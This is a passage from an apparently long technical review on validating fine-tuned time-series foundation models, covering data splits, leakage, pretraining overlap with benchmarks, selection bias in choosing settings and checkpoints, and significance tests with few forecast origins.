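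Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and found no clear sign that shorter series favour cross-validation, even though it wastes less data. However, they studied models trained from scratch to forecast one step ahead, and most of their real series had thousands of values. They also measured how accurately each validation method estimates one model's error, whereas choosing between a tuned model and the zero-shot one depends on ranking them correctly. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, a 2021 follow-up, treats ranking several models as a separate problem.

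Long contexts create another difficulty for blocked cross-validation. A 96-month series with a context of 36 months and a horizon of 12 has 49 windows. If the user holds out months 49–60, 26 windows have targets entirely outside that year, but only one of them also has its context outside it. The user therefore has to use held-out values as context during training or give up almost all the training data.

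### Gaps between training and validation

A gap removes the observations next to the validation period, which are the most closely related to it. In blocked cross-validation, the gap goes on both sides of the held-out block. Cerqueira and colleagues also tested rolling-origin validation with a gap. It ranked first on simulated series in which each value depended on the previous three, but it did worse than the repeated holdout on the real series.

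A gap between the training and validation periods of a chronological split tests forecasts made with out-of-date training data, which is realistic if the data arrive late. If hospital counts take two months to compile, for example, neither training nor context should include the two months before the forecast. If the model will have the latest observations when it is used, it should also have them in validation, because a gap would make its score too pessimistic. In the 120-month protocol, removing the year before the first validation period would cut the training data from 13 windows to one.

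If every training window ends by the forecast origin, the training targets stay out of the validation period without a gap. Validation contexts can include training months, since the model will have those values when it makes real forecasts.

### Leaving out whole series or events

A retailer may want to forecast sales of a product that was not in the training data. Holding out the whole series for some products tests this directly. The score is a weaker guide to how accurately the model will forecast future sales of the products it trained on. It can also be too optimistic if the held-out series cover the same dates as the training series, since the same shocks may affect both. Holding out both a group of series and the latest period avoids this problem but leaves less data for training.

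The same idea applies to events. In *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*, Huang, Jiang and Liu (2026) forecast fine-particle pollution during California wildfires from 2013 to 2025. A fire can last for months, so a chronological split may put its early days in training and its later days in testing. They consider this a leak because both parts share the same smoke source, weather and site. Such a split would be realistic for a forecaster who updates a model during an ongoing fire, but it is unsuitable for testing how the model will handle a new one.

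The study paired each fire with its nearest monitoring station and kept the 891 hourly sequences that lasted at least 72 hours. It divided these sequences into five groups with similar ranges of peak pollution before cutting them into training windows, so all windows from one sequence stayed in the same group. Each model trained on four groups and forecast the fifth, so the protocol holds out about 180 incidents at a time, despite its name, leave-one-incident-out.

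Every model used 48 hours of data to forecast 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The table gives averages over the three horizons and five groups, with errors in micrograms per cubic metre. The last column is the F1 score for predicting whether pollution would reach the hazardous level. It combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of hazardous periods that were predicted, so higher is better.

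| Model | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | F1, hazardous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 6.44 | 16.23 | 0.489 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 5.61 | 23.45 | 0.537 |
| Chronos-2, LoRA | 5.43 | 15.67 | 0.511 |
| Time-MoE, zero-shot | 5.92 | 14.95 | 0.468 |
| Time-MoE, LoRA | 5.49 | 14.07 | 0.486 |
| BiLSTM, trained from scratch | 5.16 | 12.58 | 0.626 |

LoRA lowered the mean absolute error by 3% for Chronos-2 and 7% for Time-MoE. It also removed many of Chronos-2's occasional very large errors, which had made its root mean squared error worse than that of repeating the last value. But Chronos-2 became slightly worse at predicting hazardous pollution, and its F1 score fell at the three lower thresholds in the study's main table. The BiLSTM, a small recurrent network trained only on the wildfire data, did better than both adapted models on every measure.

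Huang and colleagues split the sequences at random without checking for shared hours, so some test measurements were almost certainly also in the training data. Several fires can share a station at the same time, which puts the same measurements in more than one sequence. The study has 1,726,019 hourly records but only 650,091 distinct measurements, and the number of windows implies that nearly all the records are in the 891 retained sequences. This overlap cannot help a zero-shot model, so the gains from LoRA may be overstated. However, Chronos-2 had limited opportunity to memorise, since its 500 steps of 256 windows amount to less than one pass over the training windows.

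The groups are also not split by date, so a model could train on fires from 2025 and forecast one from 2013. The results therefore estimate accuracy on another fire from the same period rather than on next year's fires. Huang and colleagues did not report results for a chronological split, which would have shown how much their protocol affects the results.

### Leaks during data preparation

Even a sensible split can fail if information crosses it before training starts. Three common mistakes affect a single series:

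- Assigning overlapping windows to training and validation at random. In the 120-month series, neighbouring windows share 11 of their 12 target months. If a random fifth of the windows go to validation, a validation window in the middle of the series has at least one immediate neighbour in training about 96% of the time. A model can then lower its validation error by memorising, and early stopping will let it train for too long.
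- Scaling by statistics of the whole series. If a series averages 100 for 96 months and 130 for the last 24, its overall mean is 106. Subtracting 106 places the early months below zero, which hints at the later rise. The scale should come from training data only, as in Jerome and Simon's study, where they used the mean and standard deviation of the first 60% of each series.
- Filling gaps with later values. Suppose month 60 is missing, month 59 is 100 and month 61 is 140. Linear interpolation gives 120 for month 60, so the last value in the context already contains half of a jump that the model is supposed to predict. Repeating the last known value avoids this. Huang and colleagues instead split their series wherever a gap exceeded two hours.

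Scaling with statistics from the whole series is less dangerous for models such as Chronos-2, because they rescale each context, which undoes any earlier shift or rescaling. This does not undo other preparation that uses the whole series, such as removing an average seasonal pattern or capping outliers at a percentile.

When a dataset contains several series, information can also leak between them. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) calls this indirect leakage. It cites an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which a model forecast metro journeys without training on any metro data. The model's mean absolute error was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248 when they continued through it, because the other series showed when travel rose and fell.

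Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect in a more varied dataset. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices from outside the test set, and had it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Extending the training data for those seven indices through 2020 lowered the average error during the market crash from 217 to 190 and improved eight of ten runs. After the crash, the extra data made no difference on average.

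The remedy is to use one cutoff date for all series. A user who trains on 700 products up to month 84 should not include month 85 of any of them, even if only one product is in the validation set. The same cutoff should apply to versions of a series at different frequencies. Meyer and colleagues argue that training on the 15-minute transformer readings and testing on the weekly ones, or the reverse, is also a leak, because the weekly readings can be calculated from the 15-minute ones. Indirect leakage may explain part of LoRA's surprisingly large gain on the withheld series in the electricity study.

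### Pretraining on the benchmark

The user controls every split described so far, but not the developers' pretraining data. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets across 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same data circulate under several names and at several frequencies. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on the Australian electricity demand data, which the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used for zero-shot tests.

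The overlap may include the early part of a series, which the user intends to use for fine-tuning, or the test values themselves. In the first case, the supposedly zero-shot model has already learned from the same history, so fine-tuning has less to add. In the second, the model may have memorised some of the test values.

Both kinds of overlap make the zero-shot baseline look stronger than it is. The fine-tuned model starts from the same weights, so it also benefits from the overlap, but probably less, because fine-tuning overwrites some of what the model memorised and teaches it some of the same patterns anyway. If both errors fell by the same amount, the difference between them would still be correct. But suppose that without overlap a model's error would be 1.00 zero-shot and 0.90 after fine-tuning, a 10% improvement. If overlap lowers the zero-shot error by 0.15 but the fine-tuned error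 by only 0.03, the measured errors are 0.85 and 0.87, and fine-tuning appears to do harm.

The benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) relies on developers to report overlaps. It replaces a model's scores on the affected tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, which was the strongest model without any overlap when the benchmark was released. That works for a leaderboard, but a replaced score can't measure the effect of fine-tuning, so a fine-tuning study has to leave out the affected dataset or use a different model.

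The usual size of the distortion is unclear. The GIFT-Eval developers compared the published Moirai models, whose pretraining data included part of the benchmark, with versions trained without it. Meyer and colleagues report that on five-minute traffic data from Seattle, at a medium horizon, the largest model had a percentage error of 0.33 with the overlap and 0.85 without. On a taxi dataset at the same horizon, the model with the overlap did worse, at 0.71 compared with 0.60. The two versions were trained on different collections of data, so overlap may not explain all of either difference.

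Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They compared Chronos's forecasts for US rain gauges in its pretraining data with its forecasts for nearby gauges that were not, over the same years. The model did slightly worse on the gauges it had seen, because their rainfall was harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that the advantage from having seen a gauge was below about 5% to 6% of the loss that Chronos trains on. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more, so this upper limit is low partly because the measured difference was in the opposite direction.

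Chronos's original pretraining included each day of the rain data only about once, which may explain the small effect. Yang and colleagues also added copies of selected series to new training data and continued training six models from four families. Five of the models forecast the copied series detectably better after 8 to 80 exposures, but the small Moirai model showed no effect even after 320. TimesFM also improved on series that were in its training data only in slightly altered or blended form, so related data may give it more of an advantage.

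### Testing on data from after the cutoff

Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data from after the training cutoff of every model in a comparison, which rules out both direct and indirect leakage from pretraining. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach in its benchmark, TimesX, which updates automatically so that later models can also be tested without leakage.

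A worse score on new data does not prove that a model memorised the old data, because the new period may be harder or easier to forecast than the old one. In the rain study, the 46-million-parameter Chronos had a lower loss on data from after its release than on older data from the same group of gauges, and this difference was twice as large as the one between seen and unseen gauges. Models that could not have seen either period can serve as a control. In TimesX, the score of the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash on search trends changed by about 15% after its training cutoff, while the scores of two pretrained forecasters with no known overlap with the data changed by less than 2%.

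Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem, since both versions forecast the same months. The main obstacle is the shortage of data from after the model's release. If the 120-month history ends in November 2026, the test set starts in December 2024, ten months before the release of Chronos-2. The model's pretraining data is unlikely to include a private hospital series, but it could include related public series from those months. Restricting the test to months after the release leaves only 13, enough for one 12-month forecast or two that share 11 months.

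## Choosing checkpoints and settings from a small validation set

After splitting the history, a user has to choose the fine-tuning settings, when to stop training, and whether to use the fine-tuned model at all. These choices usually all depend on the same few validation forecasts. When a user compares many alternatives on so little data, some score well by chance, so picking the one with the best score partly selects for luck. Users can therefore overfit a validation set, much as a network overfits its training data.

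### The luck of the best candidate

Suppose a user tries four learning rates, three LoRA ranks and two training lengths, which makes 24 candidates, and that all 24 are equally accurate. Suppose each validation score has an independent standard error of 3%. The lowest of 24 normally distributed scores is on average 1.95 standard errors below their true mean, so the chosen candidate looks on average 1.95 × 3% = 5.8% better than it is, an error called selection bias.

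Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best of $N$ independent candidates, in standard errors:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\gamma \approx 0.577$. For $N = 24$ the formula gives 1.98, close to the exact value.

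Candidates' scores are rarely independent, because fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights and forecast the same months make many of the same errors. Noise that shifts all the scores equally doesn't affect which candidate is selected. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The table shows the bias for a standard error of 3%.

| Candidates | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.9 |
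|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 2.4% |

Choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, adds to the bias. Scoring 20 checkpoints in each of the 24 runs gives 480 scores to choose from. Scores from the same run are usually very similar, so the increase in bias is modest. If scores within each run have a correlation of 0.9 and the runs are independent, the bias rises from 5.8% to about 7.4%.

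If the candidates are equally good, selection bias only makes the user expect too much of the chosen one. It does harm when the zero-shot model is better than all of them. Suppose each of the 24 recipes is truly 2% worse than the zero-shot model. If their scores are independent, the best one still looks 3.8% better on average, so the user will probably switch to a worse model. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the best one looks 0.2% worse on average.

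### Evidence from other kinds of model

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial classification datasets of 64 examples each and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error. On average, the error on new data fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, while the cross-validation error kept falling.

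Having more settings to tune made overfitting to the validation data worse. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with two settings to a more flexible version with a separate setting for each input. With perfect tuning, the flexible version could never do worse, because it includes the simpler one as a special case. In practice, it was significantly better on only one dataset. On heart-disease data with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but misclassified 22.8% of new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version.

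Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance is at least as important in a validation score as lack of bias. This supports averaging scores over several forecast origins. Although scores from earlier origins understate the final model's accuracy, the average may still rank the recipes better than a single recent holdout.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found that overfitting to the validation set when choosing settings is common but usually mild. The paper reanalysed tuning runs from seven large machine-learning studies, which covered classification and regression rather than forecasting. About 60% of the runs lost nothing by following the validation score. In about 10%, the chosen settings did worse on test data than the default or the first settings tried.

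These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. Fine-tuning a strong pretrained forecaster may be more like those runs, since there is often little to gain. In a more detailed analysis of one of the seven studies, repeated cross-validation reduced the odds of any such loss by 38% compared with a single holdout, and having 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced them by 47%.

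### Backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues calculate that if 45 independent trading strategies with no skill are tested on five years of past data, the best one can be expected to have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1. The fine-tuned TimesFM's best Sharpe ratio on US stocks was also the highest of several, in this case one for each of seven horizons. By the same formula, with a standard error of 0.7, the best of seven independent horizons with no skill would average about 0.95. The real horizons overlap, so luck probably contributed less than that.

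*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) proposes a way to check a whole search for overfitting. It defines the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the strategy with the best score in one sample ranks below the median in another. To estimate this probability, the method divides the performance record into blocks, chooses the best strategy on half of the blocks, and ranks that strategy against the others on the remaining half. It repeats this for every possible way of splitting the blocks in half.

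The same check works on validation scores without extra training. Six forecast origins can be split in 20 ways into three for choosing the winner and three for testing it. If the winner on the first group often lands in the bottom half on the second, the validation ranking mostly reflects luck. Two or three origins allow too few splits for the estimate to mean much.

### Choosing the LoRA rank on test data

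The electricity study shows how selection bias can enter a comparison of fine-tuning methods. Its LoRA results for Chronos-2 use whichever rank (16, 32, 64 or 128) had the lowest test error at each level. This was rank 128 for buildings and regions, and rank 64 for cities and countries. Aliullah and colleagues disclose this and describe the comparison as retrospective.

LoRA was tried at four ranks, but full fine-tuning was tried in only one configuration. LoRA reduced the error by an average of 4.2% and full fine-tuning by 1.8%. If the four ranks were equally good, and their results had standard errors of 3% and a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best would add about one percentage point to LoRA's apparent gain. The standard errors and correlation are only illustrative, but selection could explain a good part of the difference between the two methods.

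Aliullah and colleagues chose ranks even more freely for the eight withheld series. They picked the best rank separately for each series and each error measure, so two errors reported for the same building may come from different models. A user who had to choose a rank in advance might not match those results. The study already had validation data for each series used in training, so choosing the rank on those data and reporting its test error would have removed the bias for those series.

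### Early stopping

Early stopping uses validation error to choose the number of training steps. The evaluation interval is the number of steps between validation checks. On a short series, the best checkpoint may come within a few dozen steps, so an interval of 1,000 can miss it. Very frequent checks make it more likely that a checkpoint scores best by chance, although neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that the added bias is small. Checking at steps 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 covers a wide range with few comparisons. Step 0 is the zero-shot model, which Brini's volatility experiments left out.

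Patience is the number of validation checks without improvement that the program allows before stopping training. It is hard to set when validation curves are noisy, as the table shows with invented errors for one recipe in three validation years. Each error is divided by the zero-shot error.

| Step | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.990 |
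| 100 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.983 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.987 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.017 |

With a patience of one check, training in year 1 stops at step 200 and keeps the checkpoint from step 100. With a patience of two, training continues to step 400 and reaches a lower error, but this could be due to chance.

Choosing a separate stopping point for each year also exaggerates the benefit. The best checkpoints are at steps 400, 200 and 0, and their average error is 0.953, an apparent gain of 4.7%. No one could have chosen these checkpoints in advance, because the choice depends on each year's outcomes. A better method is to run all three years to the same maximum number of steps, average the error curves and choose one step count. The lowest average error is then 0.983 at step 100, a gain of 1.7%. Even this is slightly optimistic, because it is the best result from five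 checkpoints.

When the user then retrains on all the data before the test period, no validation data remain for deciding when to stop, so the run has to use the step count already chosen. Many programs lower the learning rate gradually over the planned length of a run, so the rate is higher at step 100 of a 400-step run than at the end of a 100-step run. If the chosen checkpoint was step 100 of a 400-step run, the final run should use the same 400-step schedule and stop at step 100.

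Software does not always retrain with the validation data by default. Kumo's commercial prediction tool has an option, *refit_trainval*, that retrains the best model on the training and validation data after early stopping, but users have to turn it on. The equivalent option in AutoGluon is also off by default, so a model fine-tuned with the default settings never trains on the most recent stretch of data, although it still uses those values as context when it forecasts.

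### A decision procedure with a zero-shot fallback

The following procedure limits both the number of chances for luck and the harm it can do:

1. List the candidates before looking at any validation scores. Include the zero-shot model, the seasonal naive forecast and at most three or four fine-tuning recipes. Make the recipes clearly different, for example by changing the learning rate tenfold.
2. Forecast from the same origins with every candidate.
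3. Train each recipe with several random seeds and average the errors at each origin.
4. For each recipe, calculate the percentage gain over the zero-shot model at each origin, then the mean gain and its standard error.
5. Keep the zero-shot model unless the best recipe's mean gain is larger than its standard error.
6. Retrain the chosen recipe and compare it once with the zero-shot model on the untouched test period.

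The seasonal naive forecast is a check on the other candidates. If it beats the zero-shot model, the context or scaling may be wrong, and fine-tuning may improve results only by correcting for that mistake. If it beats all of them, classical methods are worth trying before more fine-tuning.

Comparing two models' errors year by year removes much of the noise, because a year that is hard to forecast raises both models' errors. If each model's average error has a standard error of 10% and the two averages have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.2%. Treating the averages as independent would give 14%, which would hide almost any realistic gain.

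Step 5 is a version of the one-standard-error rule, which usually means choosing the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Here the simplest candidate is the zero-shot model, which has had no fine-tuning. At step 100 in the table, the gains are 5%, 2% and −2%, with a mean of 1.7% and a standard error of 2.0%. The mean gain is less than one standard error, so the user should keep the zero-shot model.

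The rule offers little protection when many recipes are tried. If the standard error is known accurately, a recipe that is no better than the zero-shot model passes by luck about 16% of the time. If four such recipes are tried and their gains are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 50%, and with 24 recipes it is 98%. Raising the threshold to two standard errors reduces the chance for four recipes to about 9%. These chances for multiple recipes are lower if the recipes are correlated.

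Random seeds affect the order of the training windows and the starting values of LoRA adapters. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3%, the best of five seeds looks 3.5% better than a typical one, so choosing a seed by validation score is another form of selection. Averaging over seeds avoids this, but it can't compensate for having too few forecast origins. Suppose the true gain varies between years with a standard deviation of 3.5%. Over three years, using five seeds instead of one lowers the standard error of the mean gain from 2.7% to 2.2%, and adding more seeds can't lower it below 2.0%.

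### Significance tests with few origins

Researchers often compare two sets of forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two models' errors at origin $i$, $\bar d$ its mean over $n$ consecutive origins, and $\hat\gamma_k$ the estimated covariance between differences $k$ origins apart. The test statistic is

$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}.$$

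The covariances account for the overlap between forecasts with a horizon of $H$ steps. With many origins, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In the 120-month example, moving the origin one month at a time through the validation period gives 25 forecasts of 12 months each. These forecasts cover only three separate years, yet the test requires estimating a variance and 11 covariances from them, and the estimated total can be negative. A standard correction for small samples multiplies the statistic by 0.54 here and uses a slightly higher threshold, so the uncorrected statistic must reach about 3.8.

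The alternative is to use one average difference per year. With three years, the gain has to be 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. In the early-stopping example, that would take a gain of 8.7%. Three years of data can therefore be enough to detect a severe loss of accuracy, but not the improvements of a few percent that fine-tuning usually brings. Neither version accounts for selection, so testing only the best of several recipes makes its gain look more significant than it is.

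The block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the mean difference by resampling. It draws blocks of consecutive differences at random, with replacement, until it has a sample as long as the original, then calculates the mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form a confidence interval. Long enough blocks preserve the dependence between neighbouring differences.

With three years as the blocks, there are only 27 possible draws. If the gains are 5%, 2% and −2%, one of those draws (3.7%) picks the worst year all three times, and another picks the best year all three times. Because 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval runs from the worst year to the best, −2% to 5%. If all three gains were positive, the interval would exclude zero however small they were. With two equally good models, that would happen one time in eight, although a 95% interval should lie entirely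 above zero only one time in 40.

Having many series helps less than it seems when their results are correlated. If a retailer compares two models on 700 products over the same months, and the differences have a correlation of 0.05 between products, the 700 differences give only about as much information as 20 independent ones. Resampling products independently would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Resampling whole periods with all their products is safer.

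### What current tools and benchmarks do

AutoGluon makes it easy to include the zero-shot model as a candidate, but by default it uses one validation window and picks the model with the best score, however small the lead. Its "best_quality" preset uses several windows. AutoGluon also fixes the random seed by default, which makes a run easier to reproduce but does not show how much results vary between seeds.

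AutoGluon's tutorial *Forecasting with Chronos-2* compares zero-shot and fine-tuned models on 41 hourly series of building electricity use, forecasting one day ahead. Fine-tuning lowered the MASE from 0.817 to 0.808 on the validation day and from 0.696 to 0.689 on the test day, about 1% each time. The zero-shot model's error differed by 15% between the two days, so comparing the models on different days would have been useless. Two days are too few to establish a 1% gain.

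AutoGluon suggests fine-tuning when there are more than 100 series, typically longer than three times the forecast horizon. Its tutorial example has fewer series, but each contains two years of hourly data. As a safer option, AutoGluon offers a preset that combines the zero-shot Chronos-2 with a fine-tuned smaller version.

Benchmarks have more data for comparing models than a small validation set does. *fev-bench* uses up to 20 forecast origins for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for datasets with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger datasets. To compare two models, it resamples its 100 tasks 1,000 times and calculates a 95% interval for the share of tasks on which one beats the other. In the original results, Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of the other models, but the intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlapped too much to rank them. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned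 In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports the same kind of interval for a newer model, iAmTime, which performed about as well as Chronos-2.

These results help a user pick a pretrained model without using private validation data. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) listed TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0 as the leaders among 29 methods. But the intervals describe how the ranking might change with a different set of tasks, and a model that beats the others on most tasks can still do worse on a particular hospital's patient counts.

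### Can a tiny dataset spare any validation data?

One objection is that a short series has no data to spare. Bailey and colleagues call a single holdout clearly inadequate for small samples because it leaves too little data for both fitting and testing. They cite a recommendation against using a holdout when the sample has fewer than 1,000 observations. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque in which reserving an additional set just for the final choice made models perform worse on new data. Cawley and Talbot prefer to avoid selection altogether for very small datasets.

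Holding data back for validation does less harm to a pretrained forecaster than to a model trained from scratch. The zero-shot model needs no training data, and it can still use the held-out months as context in real forecasts. If the user retrains the fine-tuned model with those months afterwards, it goes without them only during validation. Validation therefore makes fine-tuning look a little worse than it will be, which biases the choice toward the zero-shot model.

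The possible benefit is much larger. Suppose a recipe is equally likely to lower the error by 4% or raise it by 12%, and the validation estimate of the gain has a standard error of 3%. Always fine-tuning raises the error by 4% on average. Under the one-standard-error rule, the user accepts the good recipe about 63% of the time and almost never accepts the bad one, so the error falls by 1.3% on average. A large increase in error is a realistic risk, since full fine-tuning raised Chronos-2's error by 36% on small GIFT-Eval datasets.

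If a series is too short for even two or three validation forecasts, the user can't check whether fine-tuning helps, and the zero-shot model is the safer choice. A user who still wants to fine-tune can fix one cautious recipe in advance and average its forecasts equally with the zero-shot ones. Under quantile loss, averaging at least halves any increase in error from fine-tuning.

The objection is stronger when applied to a separate test period. A researcher who publishes a comparison needs a test period because the winning validation score is biased. Someone who only needs next year's forecast may do better using those months for validation. In the 120-month example, that would give five validation years instead of three and reduce the standard error of the mean gain by about 23%. However, the user would have no unbiased estimate of the chosen model's accuracy until new outcomes arrived.
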